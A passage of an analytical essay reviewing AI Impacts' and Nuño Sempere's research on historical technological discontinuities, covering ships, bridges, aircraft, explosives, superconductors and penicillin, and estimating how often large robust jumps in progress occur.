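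*Warrior* is also the only one of the eleven that AI Impacts judged robust. A real jump is plausible because it was one of the first two armor-plated warships with iron hulls, and wooden ships were already near the limit of what wood could support. The researchers worried that the old tonnage formula might exaggerate the size of steamships, which were longer for their width, so they also checked displacement, the weight of the water a floating ship pushes aside. *Warrior* was still 59 years ahead by that measure. Three of the remaining ships (*Ville de Paris*, *Hibernia* and *Queen*) were 25 to 41 years ahead, but the researchers found no dramatically different technology in them.

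When a trend outruns its own extrapolation eleven times, one should suspect the extrapolation. AI Impacts noticed that 1/tonnage³ falls in a roughly straight line over time. In that case tonnage follows a hyperbola,

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. A hyperbola of this kind rises more and more steeply and reaches infinity at a finite date. Here that date is about 1869, when the straight line hits zero. Relative to this curve, none of the eleven ships is even ten years ahead. AI Impacts does not know why ship size would have grown hyperbolically, and the growth must have departed from the curve before long, since nobody built an infinitely large ship.

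The most extreme case is the SS *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship launched in 1858. AI Impacts calculated its size as 22,990 tons, about six times the Navy's record. The researchers had no long series for ships in general, so they used the Navy's as a stand-in. The world's largest ship is always at least as large as the Navy's largest, and in 1855 the world's largest, the RMS *Persia*, was only about 4 percent larger. The record for all ships therefore cannot have been rising much faster than the Navy's, so a ship far ahead of one trend was about as far ahead of the other.

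The *Great Eastern* is a discontinuity of 416 years in tonnage and 407 in displacement on an exponential trend, but only 11 and 13 years on the hyperbolic trends. The hyperbolic figure for tonnage is calculated from 1/tonnage³, multiplied here by a trillion for readability. This value fell from 284 in 1637 to 17.5 in 1855, or by 1.22 a year, and the *Great Eastern* lowered it to 0.08 in 1858. That is about 14 years of progress in three years, which puts the ship 11 years ahead of the trend. The trend reaches infinite tonnage in 1869, so even an infinitely large ship launched in 1858 would have been only 11 years ahead. The small number therefore doesn't show that the *Great Eastern* was an ordinary ship.

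The result also depends on which hyperbola one picks. The researchers chose the third power because it fitted the data, and a different power gives a different answer. Applying the procedure to the same tonnages, with every trend starting in 1637, gives:

| Assumed past trend | *Warrior* | *Great Eastern* |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage rises in a straight line | 148 years | 1,787 years |
| Tonnage grows exponentially | 77 years | 416 years |
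| 1/tonnage falls in a straight line | 37 years | 115 years |
| 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line | 7 years | 11 years |

AI Impacts gives nine years for *Warrior* on the last curve, which is also below the ten-year threshold. Depending on the curve, *Warrior* could be a large discontinuity, a moderate one or none. The *Great Eastern* is at least ten years ahead on every curve, so it counts as a discontinuity on all of them, but the size of the discontinuity is less certain.

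Later ships don't show which curve was right. The exponential trend predicted a ship as big as the *Great Eastern* in 2274, but the RMS *Oceanic* surpassed it in length in 1899, and the RMS *Celtic* surpassed it in gross tonnage, a later measure of a ship's volume, in 1901. Sempere therefore calls the *Great Eastern* a discontinuity of about 40 years. That figure is the time other shipbuilders took to catch up rather than years of past progress, and nobody could have calculated it in 1858.

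Poorly fitting curves may have created discontinuities in other trends too. The researchers switched between treating ten trends as linear and as exponential as the data came in, and AI Impacts reports that all ten contained discontinuities. The twenty trends that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain any. This is only suggestive, because a real jump can itself make a linear trend start to look exponential. But some of the measured discontinuities may be steady acceleration that the assumed curve missed. The effects of recursive feedback could be mistaken for a discontinuity in the same way, because it might also make progress accelerate faster than an exponential.

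## What happened in bridges, aircraft, explosives and the other main cases?

The record length for a bridge span, the distance between two neighboring supports, has grown unevenly. Unlike ship size, it has followed no recognizable curve, and neither a straight line nor an exponential fits it closely. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) divides the record into five linear periods and finds eight discontinuities, four of them equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

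### Bridges and buildings

AI Impacts measured bridges by span length rather than total length because span length should track technology more closely. A builder with more money can probably add spans more easily than make each span longer. The data come mostly from Wikipedia's lists of record bridges, which AI Impacts did not check.

| Bridge | Year | Main span (feet) | Discontinuity (years) | A jump under every linear trend tried? |
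|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakzam | 1430 | 449 | 2,230 | yes |
| Menai | 1826 | 577 | 146 | no |
| Great Suspension Bridge | 1834 | 889 | 403 | yes |
| Wheeling | 1849 | 1,010 | 70 | no |
| Niagara Clifton | 1869 | 1,260 | 14 | yes |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,501 | 132 | yes |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 19 | no |
| Akashi Kaikyo | 1998 | 6,532 | 56 | yes |

The Chakzam Bridge in Tibet has by far the largest figure, mainly because spans had hardly grown before it. The record span grew by an average of 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterward. An extra hundred feet equals 400 years of growth at the first rate and about three at the second.

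The last column comes from a small, informal experiment with different trend lines. Only the George Washington Bridge passed the stricter robustness judgment. AI Impacts' 2020 update gives two partial explanations for its length. The bridge connects New York City with New Jersey and was the world's busiest for motor vehicles as of 2016, so a crossing there was unusually valuable. Its designers also used a new theory of bridge design, which let them leave out the usual trusses and make the bridge much thinner for its length than other suspension bridges.

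For buildings, money and ambition seem to matter more than new engineering. According to the same update, the record height for structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 meters. Then the Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, starting with the Pyramid of Djoser at 62.5 meters and ending with one of 146.5 meters. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. The most recent robust jump in height is the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which in 2009 was 90 years ahead of the trend for buildings.

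Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) argues that many of the height and ship-size records happened mainly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something large, using materials and methods that were already available. If so, these jumps are poor evidence about how suddenly technology itself improves, though they do show that a record can stay far below what is possible until someone decides to pay for a better one.

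### Jumps and changes of pace

Official airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. It was a 19-year jump in 1956 by the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* says that Fairey designed the single-seater, which had a triangular wing and an afterburner, after the government decided that Britain was far behind in supersonic aircraft.

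Before the Fairey Delta 2's flight in 1956, the airspeed record had risen by 16 mph a year, so the flight's jump of 19 years of progress was about 300 mph. From then until 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year. That average seems to start from the record before the flight, and so to include the jump. Without the jump, the record still rose by roughly 100 mph a year, enough to gain another 300 mph in three years. A forecaster who expected growth to return to 16 mph a year after the flight would soon have been wrong by much more than the size of the jump.

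A lasting shift of this kind is a growth-rate change, and it can also happen without a large jump. AI Impacts reports that the land speed record went from rising 1.8 mph a year to rising 164 mph a year when jet-propelled cars arrived, but the first jet cars to beat ordinary ones did not beat them by much. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) suggests that people may introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, before it works well. The new technology would then overtake the old one by a small margin and keep improving.

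Superconductors show both a jump and a change of pace. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and since their discovery in 1911 researchers had slowly found ones that worked at higher temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) puts the rate at 0.41 kelvin a year. The accepted theory appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin, which was 26 years ahead of the trend, and in 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin. Applying the formula from the previous section to the second discovery gives

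(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The first discovery was theoretically surprising because it came from an unexpected class of materials and broke the supposed limit, but only the second was a large jump. Perhaps researchers happened to find a fairly ordinary member of the new class first. If they had found the 93-kelvin material first, the same scientific discovery would have produced one bigger jump.

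Korzekwa thinks progress often speeds up after a major advance, but not always. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. The obvious exception is computer hardware, which has improved remarkably smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology. Korzekwa argues that progress speeds up in the short term because a first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and because engineers learn faster once they have a working device to study.

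### How a threshold releases accumulated progress

Airspeed records contain no jump before 1956, but aircraft produced a very large one in 1919 in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Until then ships held the record. Passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, and their speeds had risen slowly for decades. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. AI Impacts gives their average speed as 106 knots, around four times that of the fastest liner, and the discontinuity as 351 years.

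Aircraft had not suddenly become fast. The Wright brothers' first powered airplane had a top speed of about 30 mph in 1903, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Aircraft speed roughly quadrupled over the next sixteen years with no effect on the Atlantic record, because no aircraft could qualify for it. The rule for the record amounts to this:

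- While aircraft range is less than the width of the ocean, record speed = ship speed.
- Once aircraft range reaches the width of the ocean, record speed = ship speed or aircraft speed, whichever is higher.

The record depends on ship speed, aircraft speed and aircraft range. All three can improve smoothly, and the record will still jump when aircraft can first fly far enough. The size of the jump depends on how much faster aircraft are than ships by then. The airspeed series supports this explanation, because it covers the same technology with no minimum range, and nothing in it around 1919 was even ten years ahead of trend.

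The crossing also shows that a record can have little practical value. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa points out that turning a bomber into an ocean-crossing aircraft means optimizing heavily for range, even if that sacrifices other useful features such as the ability to carry bombs. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918, involved similar tradeoffs. Its shells reached an altitude of 42,300 meters, which AI Impacts counts as a 227-year discontinuity, but it fired a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could barely be aimed at anything smaller than a city. That was accurate enough for the Germans, who wanted to frighten Parisians. Engineers could possibly have built such a gun much earlier if anybody had wanted one.

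With intercontinental missiles, range and speed are tied together. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first missile of this type. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots and the discontinuity at about 500 years. The researchers were fairly unsure of the speed, but could show that the jump had to be at least a century. For a smaller jump, the missile would have had to cross the ocean at a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, and goes farthest when launched at 45 degrees. Its launch speed v would then be about 3,270 knots, or 1,680 meters per second. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its range would be

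v² / g = 1,680² / 9.8 ≈ 288,000 meters

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is less than 300 kilometers, nowhere near the width of the Atlantic. By the same kind of calculation, AI Impacts found that even the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots. An early aircraft could in principle have crossed slowly and improved from there, but a ballistic missile that crosses at all has to do it very fast.

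The missile jump was not inevitable. If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, they would have raised the record before missiles could cross the Atlantic. The jump was also fairly predictable. Someone following both trends in the 1950s could have seen that rockets were gaining on aircraft and worked out how fast they would travel once they could reach another continent. But a forecaster who looked only at past Atlantic crossings would have had no warning.

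The transatlantic telegraph seems to be another case of this kind. People already used telegraphs on land, but until 1858 a message had to cross the ocean by ship, which took over a week. AI Impacts measured the first working cable as a discontinuity of 2,085 years. That cable failed within weeks, and AI Impacts measured its 1866 replacement as another discontinuity, of 1,335 years. Both figures are for a 140-character message. The first cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The researchers found no discontinuity between 1840 and 2015 when they instead measured the capacity of communication links multiplied by the distance covered.

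### Explosives

The atomic bomb is a common example of a sudden technological leap. The usual measure of an explosive's power is its relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* traces the rise in this factor from about 0.5 for gunpowder, around the year 800, to about 2 for hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb, in 1942. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500.

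On an exponential trend, one can measure the jump by counting doublings. Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, which took 1,142 years, or 571 years each. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes

log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.14 doublings

and at the old rate these would have needed 11.14 × 571 ≈ 6,360 years. AI Impacts gives around 7,000 years, while 6,000 is another published figure for the same jump. Rounding is enough to account for the gap. If the best chemical explosive was really 1.8 times as effective as TNT, the answer is about 7,000 years, and if one shortens the earlier period to an even thousand years, it is about 5,600. The choice of trend matters more. AI Impacts still got more than 3,000 years when it left out gunpowder, and a straight line through the rounded figures gives 3.4 million years. All these answers agree that the jump was enormous, and the exact number of years carries little information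 beyond that.

Progress in explosives then sped up too. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that by 1960 the best explosive was five million times as effective as TNT. That is ten more doublings in fifteen years, or one every year and a half.

The jump in explosives probably happened mainly because there is no energy source between chemical and nuclear reactions, so explosives could not progress gradually from one to the other. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear explosives change the atomic nuclei, where far more energy is available. In the table of energy sources that Grace used, the chemical source with the most energy is compressed hydrogen, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the nuclear source with the least is the decay of tritium, at 583,529.

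A gap in the available energy doesn't quite explain a jump in the weapons, though. The first nuclear bombs could have used their fuel so inefficiently that they were only slightly better than TNT, as the first jet cars were only slightly better than ordinary ones. Grace answered that a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that this basically ruled out weak nuclear weapons. A commenter objected that weak ones are possible. Low-grade plutonium tends to blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with the force of ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its energy per weight looks much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. The argument depends on whether a weak bomb would have been significantly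 easier to build in 1945, which neither commenter settled.

The critical mass may not matter much to the size of the jump. Grace had pointed out a month earlier that physicists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had improved steadily over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. A critical mass can explain why the improvement came in one step, but not why it was so large or took less than a decade.

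The war explains some of the speed. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost more than $20 billion in 2014 dollars. Grace guessed that the United States spent so much partly because it wanted the weapon quickly, and partly because such a powerful weapon could be worth a very high price. She thought at least one coincidence remained, since physicists happened to learn how to release nuclear energy just before the largest war in history.

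### Energy per pound or energy per dollar

An army that wants to blow things up cheaply cares about energy per dollar, and on that measure the first atomic bombs were nothing special. AI Impacts compared the cost of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
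| Early atomic bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
| US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The evidence is weak. The estimate for the cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before takeoff, whether he knew the price of his cargo, and the pilot answered "About $25 million." The prices for conventional bombs cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb, so they may be far too low. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity on this measure. The table makes a large, sudden gain in cost-effectiveness look unlikely, but it can't show which kind of bomb was cheaper.

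*Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) gives two reasons to expect smoother progress in energy per dollar. First, people start projects when they first become worth the money. If costs fall a little every year, a great bargain this year was already a good deal last year, and somebody would have done it then. Grace rejected this explanation for the bomb because nobody had considered building one earlier and decided against it as too expensive. A few years before its first use, most physicists did not think it possible. Second, people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Grace thought the case of the bomb gave this second explanation some support.

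She also saw that energy per dollar might be too narrow a measure. One aircraft can deliver an atomic bomb, while an equivalent load of ordinary bombs needs a fleet, and the planes and crews seem to cost much more than the bombs. The cost of delivering an explosion may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not. If so, energy per pound mattered because it changed the cost of the whole operation.

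The question of metrics came up again in 2022, after Korzekwa argued that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. Korzekwa treated the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to build a practical weapon quickly, secretly and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything. With more time and uranium, they would probably have started with a test device that was useless as a weapon.

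A critic in the online discussion strongly disagreed, arguing that obtaining the uranium and plutonium was the hardest part and that the physics of critical mass left little reason to build something weaker first. The critic also objected to drawing trend lines at all, because somebody can always find a metric and a time window that make an invention look gradual. Energy per dollar was the metric that made the bomb look ordinary. In the critic's view, the postwar world was determined by the fact that physics allows an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as chemical ones. Anyone who had studied the masses of uranium and its fission products could have predicted this, but a graph of earlier explosives would not have shown it.

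Korzekwa replied that the useless first device would have been too large and heavy, not too weak. For example, the simpler design for a plutonium bomb would not have fitted on an aircraft. The critic answered that Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, was a crude, heavy and inefficient prototype that still far outclassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point, but added that Little Boy contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, a strong reason to get a design right the first time. Korzekwa said the laser's physical advantage over other lights was at least as great, but the first laser was not very useful, because its inventor could cheaply build another.

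AI Impacts reported both measures for the bomb and counted the energy-per-weight jump as large and robust. The critic is right that a metric chosen afterward can make almost anything look smooth, but that doesn't describe this case well. The warning about physics is more damaging. The record of chemical explosives contained no sign of the jump in 1945, so even a thousand years of smooth progress can't show whether a jump is near. Counting jumps across many technologies is an attempt to avoid this problem, because the count doesn't depend on predicting a jump from any single trend.

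The better metric depends on the purpose. A general deciding how many planes to send needs to know energy per pound, while a treasury buying explosives in bulk needs to know energy per dollar. Energy per pound seems more relevant to whether a technology can abruptly change what people can do, because high energy per pound let a single aircraft destroy a city.

### Printing and penicillin

Some inventions commonly called revolutionary left no clear jump in the data, including Johannes Gutenberg's mid-fifteenth-century printing press. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* reports two discontinuities after the press, but the data were too sparse and noisy for either to be robust. Book prices fell steeply after the press arrived, but they had apparently also fallen steeply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The clearest effect was faster growth in book production, whose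 doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

Doctors generally credit penicillin with the steep decline of syphilis in the 1940s, so AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for a sudden drop in American cases and deaths. Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, but the largest single drop, in 1944, was only four years ahead of the trend. That trend covered just three years, because the researchers found no figures from before 1941. The decline in deaths was at most five years ahead of its trend, and that was around 1940, when there was not yet enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people. The government had launched a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which may explain part of the early decline.

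National statistics could hide a sudden improvement in the drug itself, since hospitals take time to adopt a new treatment, so AI Impacts also compared cure rates. The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, compared with about 85 percent for penicillin in an early series. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients finished it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could get a full dose. Multiplying the completion and cure rates gives about 23 cures for every 100 patients who started the older treatment and about 85 for penicillin, nearly four times as many. The comparison is rough, because the studies may not have defined a cure in the same way.

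Such a large gain could still be ordinary progress, because the previous advance may have been just as large. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug introduced in 1910 and known at the time as the "magic bullet", had replaced mercury, which was often deadly, could take years and did not clearly work. AI Impacts guessed that penicillin was not a large discontinuity even counting the side effects and months of treatment it spared people, but it had no figures for either and did not try to calculate a discontinuity.

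## How common were large jumps?

Penicillin was one of many suggested discontinuities that looked like ordinary progress in the data. AI Impacts completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, since some technologies have several natural measures. Twenty of these trends contained a total of 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, and the other eighteen contained none.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
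|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| At least 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

Many of the 25 large discontinuities that AI Impacts did not judge robust would be hard to spot on a graph. In 1876, for example, Rouen Cathedral surpassed the tallest existing freestanding structure by less than four meters. That counts as a 307-year discontinuity because the record had risen by an average of about a centimeter a year since 10,000 BC.

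Ten events produced the 14 large robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun, the 1919 flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the 1987 superconductor and the R-7 missile. The pyramid counts three times because it appears in three overlapping series of structure heights, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count twice each.

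Grouping the trends by case study to account for this overlap gives a higher figure than 32 percent. Nine of the 21 case studies, or 43 percent, contain a large robust discontinuity. Three of the nine concern speed across the Atlantic, and counting them as one gives seven out of 19, or 37 percent.

### Why the counts differ

Some sources give other totals, mostly from earlier stages of the work. In January 2015 Grace had found "a couple of really big jumps, a couple of smaller jumps" and a number of uncertain cases. AI Impacts' page on the likelihood of a discontinuity in AI gives around five verified examples and notes that the investigation was incomplete. At one point the main page listed 68 discontinuities in 17 trends, 37 of them large. The final tally has twenty more discontinuities but only two more large ones.

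AI Impacts' 2020 update gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. Its breakdown of the trends by shape also adds up to 37, so Grace may have added one late without revising every figure. The statistics are based on 38 trends.

The update also mentions 53 events that were "smaller or less robust" than the main ten. Five of them were robust but represented less than a century of progress: HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The other 48 were not robust.

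The total of 88 is also a little arbitrary. It includes only five of the eight bridge discontinuities from the previous section, the ones that counted as discontinuities under every trend line the researchers tried.

### Per year, per record or per unit of progress

AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends, many of which span centuries. Whether the jumps were rare depends on the measure. On average, they occurred at a rate of 0.1 percent per year in each trend, made up 1.4 percent of new data points, and accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

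The bridge series shows how one jump can produce three different numbers. The record span grew from 105 feet in 27 BC to 6,532 feet in 1998, and the only large robust discontinuity was the George Washington Bridge. That is one jump in roughly 2,000 years, or 0.05 percent per year, and one in about twenty records, or 5 percent. The bridge also added 1,651 feet to the record, 26 percent of the growth over the whole period.

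The choice of unit matters a great deal for a forecast. If the chance of a large robust jump is 0.1 percent each year, independently of what happened before, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent

If the chance is 1.4 percent for each new data point, the chance of at least one in ten data points is

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰ ≈ 13 percent

The two calculations agree only if records come about fourteen years apart, so they give different results for the same decade in a field that sets one record a year.

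Pilots set about sixty airspeed records between 1903 and the Fairey Delta 2's flight in 1956. For that period, the yearly rate implies a 5 percent chance of a large robust jump, and the rate per data point implies 57 percent. There was no such jump, which fits the yearly rate better, though one trend can't show which rate is right. The explosives series, by contrast, has only five entries before the atomic bomb, so the bomb is one record in six. The rate per data point therefore depends partly on how often people recorded progress.

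Long stretches of early history cause a similar problem for the yearly rate. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged them, so a short series counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the years gives a rate of about 0.02 percent. That figure is lower even though it seems to include discontinuities of every size, because the altitude series starts around 350,000 BC and supplies most of the years.

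Neither calculation describes the modern period well. Apart from the Pyramid of Djoser, all the large robust jumps happened between 1858 and 1987. If all 38 trends covered the whole period from 1850 to 2000, they would supply 5,700 trend-years. Of the 14 discontinuities, 11 fall in that period, which gives a rate of about 0.2 percent per trend per year. The actual rate is higher because several of the series cover only part of the period.

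If one picks a level of performance at random between the start and the end of a typical trend, there is about a 14 percent chance that the technology first passed that level in a large robust jump. This is different from the chance that a trend will jump. The figure is 16 percent if one measures progress in logarithms, and 38 percent in trends that had at least one such jump. So large jumps can be very unusual in any given year and still account for a good part of a technology's total progress.

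### Selection and missing data

AI Impacts knew its collection of trends was skewed toward jumps, so it describes these rates as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

Selection of this kind can have a very large effect. Suppose that only 5 percent of all trends contain a large robust jump, but that people are eight times as likely to suggest a trend that does. The share among suggested trends is then

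(0.05 × 8) / (0.05 × 8 + 0.95) ≈ 30 percent

which is close to what AI Impacts found. If people were no better than chance at picking jumpy trends, the true share would be about 32 percent. The result by itself cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

In AI Impacts' 2020 update, Grace thought that the group's deliberate efforts to seek out jumps had not been very effective, since it found many where it wasn't necessarily looking. That would make the bias smaller than it appears. But the collection also included a lot of the kind of metric that jumped most often. She took this as some evidence that the group had succeeded in focusing on discontinuous things, though she added that such metrics may be easier to measure.

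Missing data can make large jumps seem rarer than they were. The researchers examined some trends over fairly short periods, so they may have missed earlier or later jumps. For each of seven trends, they generally had only enough data to check whether one particular development was plausibly a jump, and they found none. The robustness judgment also excludes real jumps if the earlier record is too patchy to show a clear trend. Readers of the update quickly proposed more candidates, including the shipping container and the use of chromium to tan leather.

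One reader pointed out that measuring jumps in years of progress creates a less obvious bias. A century of progress is a gain of about 65 percent for a technology that improves by 0.5 percent a year, but nearly 14,000 times for one that improves by 10 percent a year. A fast-moving technology therefore needs a much larger improvement to qualify as a large discontinuity, so the measure may miss recent jumps that people at the time would have found shocking.

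The 32 percent figure is probably too high for an arbitrary trend, because the researchers were looking for jumps. But it is an upper bound only if this selection added more jumps to the count than poor data and the definition of a jump removed. AI Impacts could not measure either effect.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

One remedy is to choose technologies without regard to whether they jumped. Nuño Sempere, who had earlier studied ship sizes and journeys around the world, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list includes condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines, and its editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it had a discontinuity and how big it was.

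Of the 50 technologies on the list, Sempere thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the definite or possible discontinuities (24 percent of the list) were "big": aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA).

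To compare this with AI Impacts' result, Sempere assumed that about a third of the big discontinuities would turn out to be large and robust if examined thoroughly. That gives four technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, which Sempere rounded to 10 percent.

Sempere also estimated the yearly chance of a big discontinuity. Excluding printing, the first big discontinuity came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This suggests a chance of roughly 1 percent per year for a technology that has such a discontinuity at some point. Multiplying that by the 10 percent chance that a technology has one gives 0.1 percent per year, the same as AI Impacts' figure.

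The agreement between the two yearly rates is weaker support than it seems. Sempere's 0.1 percent depends on the assumed one third, and the average wait covers only technologies that did jump. AI Impacts' rate also includes thousands of years of early history that Sempere's mostly leaves out.

An AI Impacts researcher replied by describing the search as a series of filters. People suggest some technologies, researchers pick out the strong candidates after brief research, and they then measure carefully to find which of those had a large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts' 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that pass the last filter, while Sempere's 24 percent is more like the share of all technologies that become strong candidates.

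If so, one should multiply the two. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies on Sempere's list. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts found three to be discontinuous, all large and robust. Three out of seven is 43 percent, and 43 percent of 24 percent is about 10 percent. Eight cases are too few to test Sempere's one third precisely, but they are compatible with it.

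The researcher also worried that some of Sempere's categories are much broader than others. "Robotics" contains many technologies, so it could easily include a jump even if jumps are rare in each one. Sempere checked this by dividing the list into broad and narrow categories. Five of the 21 broad categories and seven of the 29 narrow ones had a big discontinuity, about 24% of each group. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad categories, which gives the worry some support.

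Another reader thought 24 percent was reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but disputed several of the twelve cases. Petroleum use may have risen abruptly without any abrupt gain in people's ability to heat their homes or travel. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. The reader also described flight, spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the polymerase chain reaction as new capabilities. AI Impacts would count these only if they improved some older measure, as nuclear weapons did, so the two investigations were counting slightly different things.

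A more hostile critic considered the distinction almost useless because hindsight can make nearly anything look continuous. The critic thought it better to ask whether an advance was abrupt for large groups who had to respond to it. Large ships, for example, would have seemed an abrupt advance to the Aztecs even if shipbuilders had developed them gradually. Sempere answered that the survey had not explained jumps away like this, and that if it had, the 24 percent figure would be too low.

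The answer addresses the charge of bias, but the critic's other point still holds. A count of jumps in performance doesn't show how often a technology surprises outsiders, because smooth progress can also surprise them if they aren't following it.

Sempere admitted that an interest in discontinuities might have produced false positives, and suggested pooling many people's judgments. Sempere also made mistakes by working so quickly. Sempere at first attributed the sudden success of European printing to methods borrowed from China, then marked the explanation as probably wrong after a reader objected that Gutenberg's system for casting type had no Chinese precedent. Even so, of the two estimates, only Sempere's starts from technologies that nobody had picked for their jumps. About 10 percent seems a better starting guess than 32 percent for the chance that a technology has a large robust jump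 at some point in its history, though the true figure could easily be 5 or 20 percent.

### Where the jumps clustered

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they describe and by how closely they track what people want. Most of the discontinuities were in one category, "product features". A product feature is a desirable characteristic of a usable thing, such as the size of a ship, that falls well short of the thing's whole purpose. The 16 product features had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, or 4.6 per trend. The other 22 metrics, which include superconducting temperatures and deaths from syphilis, had 0.7 per trend. Product features averaged 2.0 large discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.3 for the other metrics.

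Much of the difference comes from a few trends that jumped repeatedly. Thirteen of the product features (81 percent) had at least one discontinuity, compared with 32 percent of the other metrics. Product features were therefore about two and a half times as likely to have a discontinuity, but they had more than six times as many discontinuities per trend. Eight closely related trends in structure height and ship size accounted for 46 of the 88 discontinuities.

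Measures of overall value had no discontinuities. This would matter if it held up, because people usually care more about value than about single features. But there were only three such measures, including the price of books and the cost of explosives, and their data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed a jump. Six measures of how well products do their main job had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

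Among trends that had any discontinuity, 70 percent had more than one. A trend that has jumped before may therefore be more likely to jump again, though a badly fitting curve would also produce repeated discontinuities, as may have happened with warships. Large robust jumps recurred much less often. Only two of the 12 trends had a second one, and both measured speed across the Atlantic. Transatlantic speed records account for four of the ten large robust events.

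Most of the discontinuities happened after 1800, a period with better data and faster progress. But they do not seem to have become steadily more common since then. Of the nine robust events since 1900, including the smaller ones, seven had happened by 1960.

Grace warned in AI Impacts' 2020 update that these patterns might partly reflect what people notice. If outsiders recognize jumps in building size more easily than jumps in laboratory measurements, they will suggest the building jumps and overlook the laboratory ones.

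### Jumps and changes of pace

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, according to the same update. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity also had such a change, compared with at most one of the 18 without.

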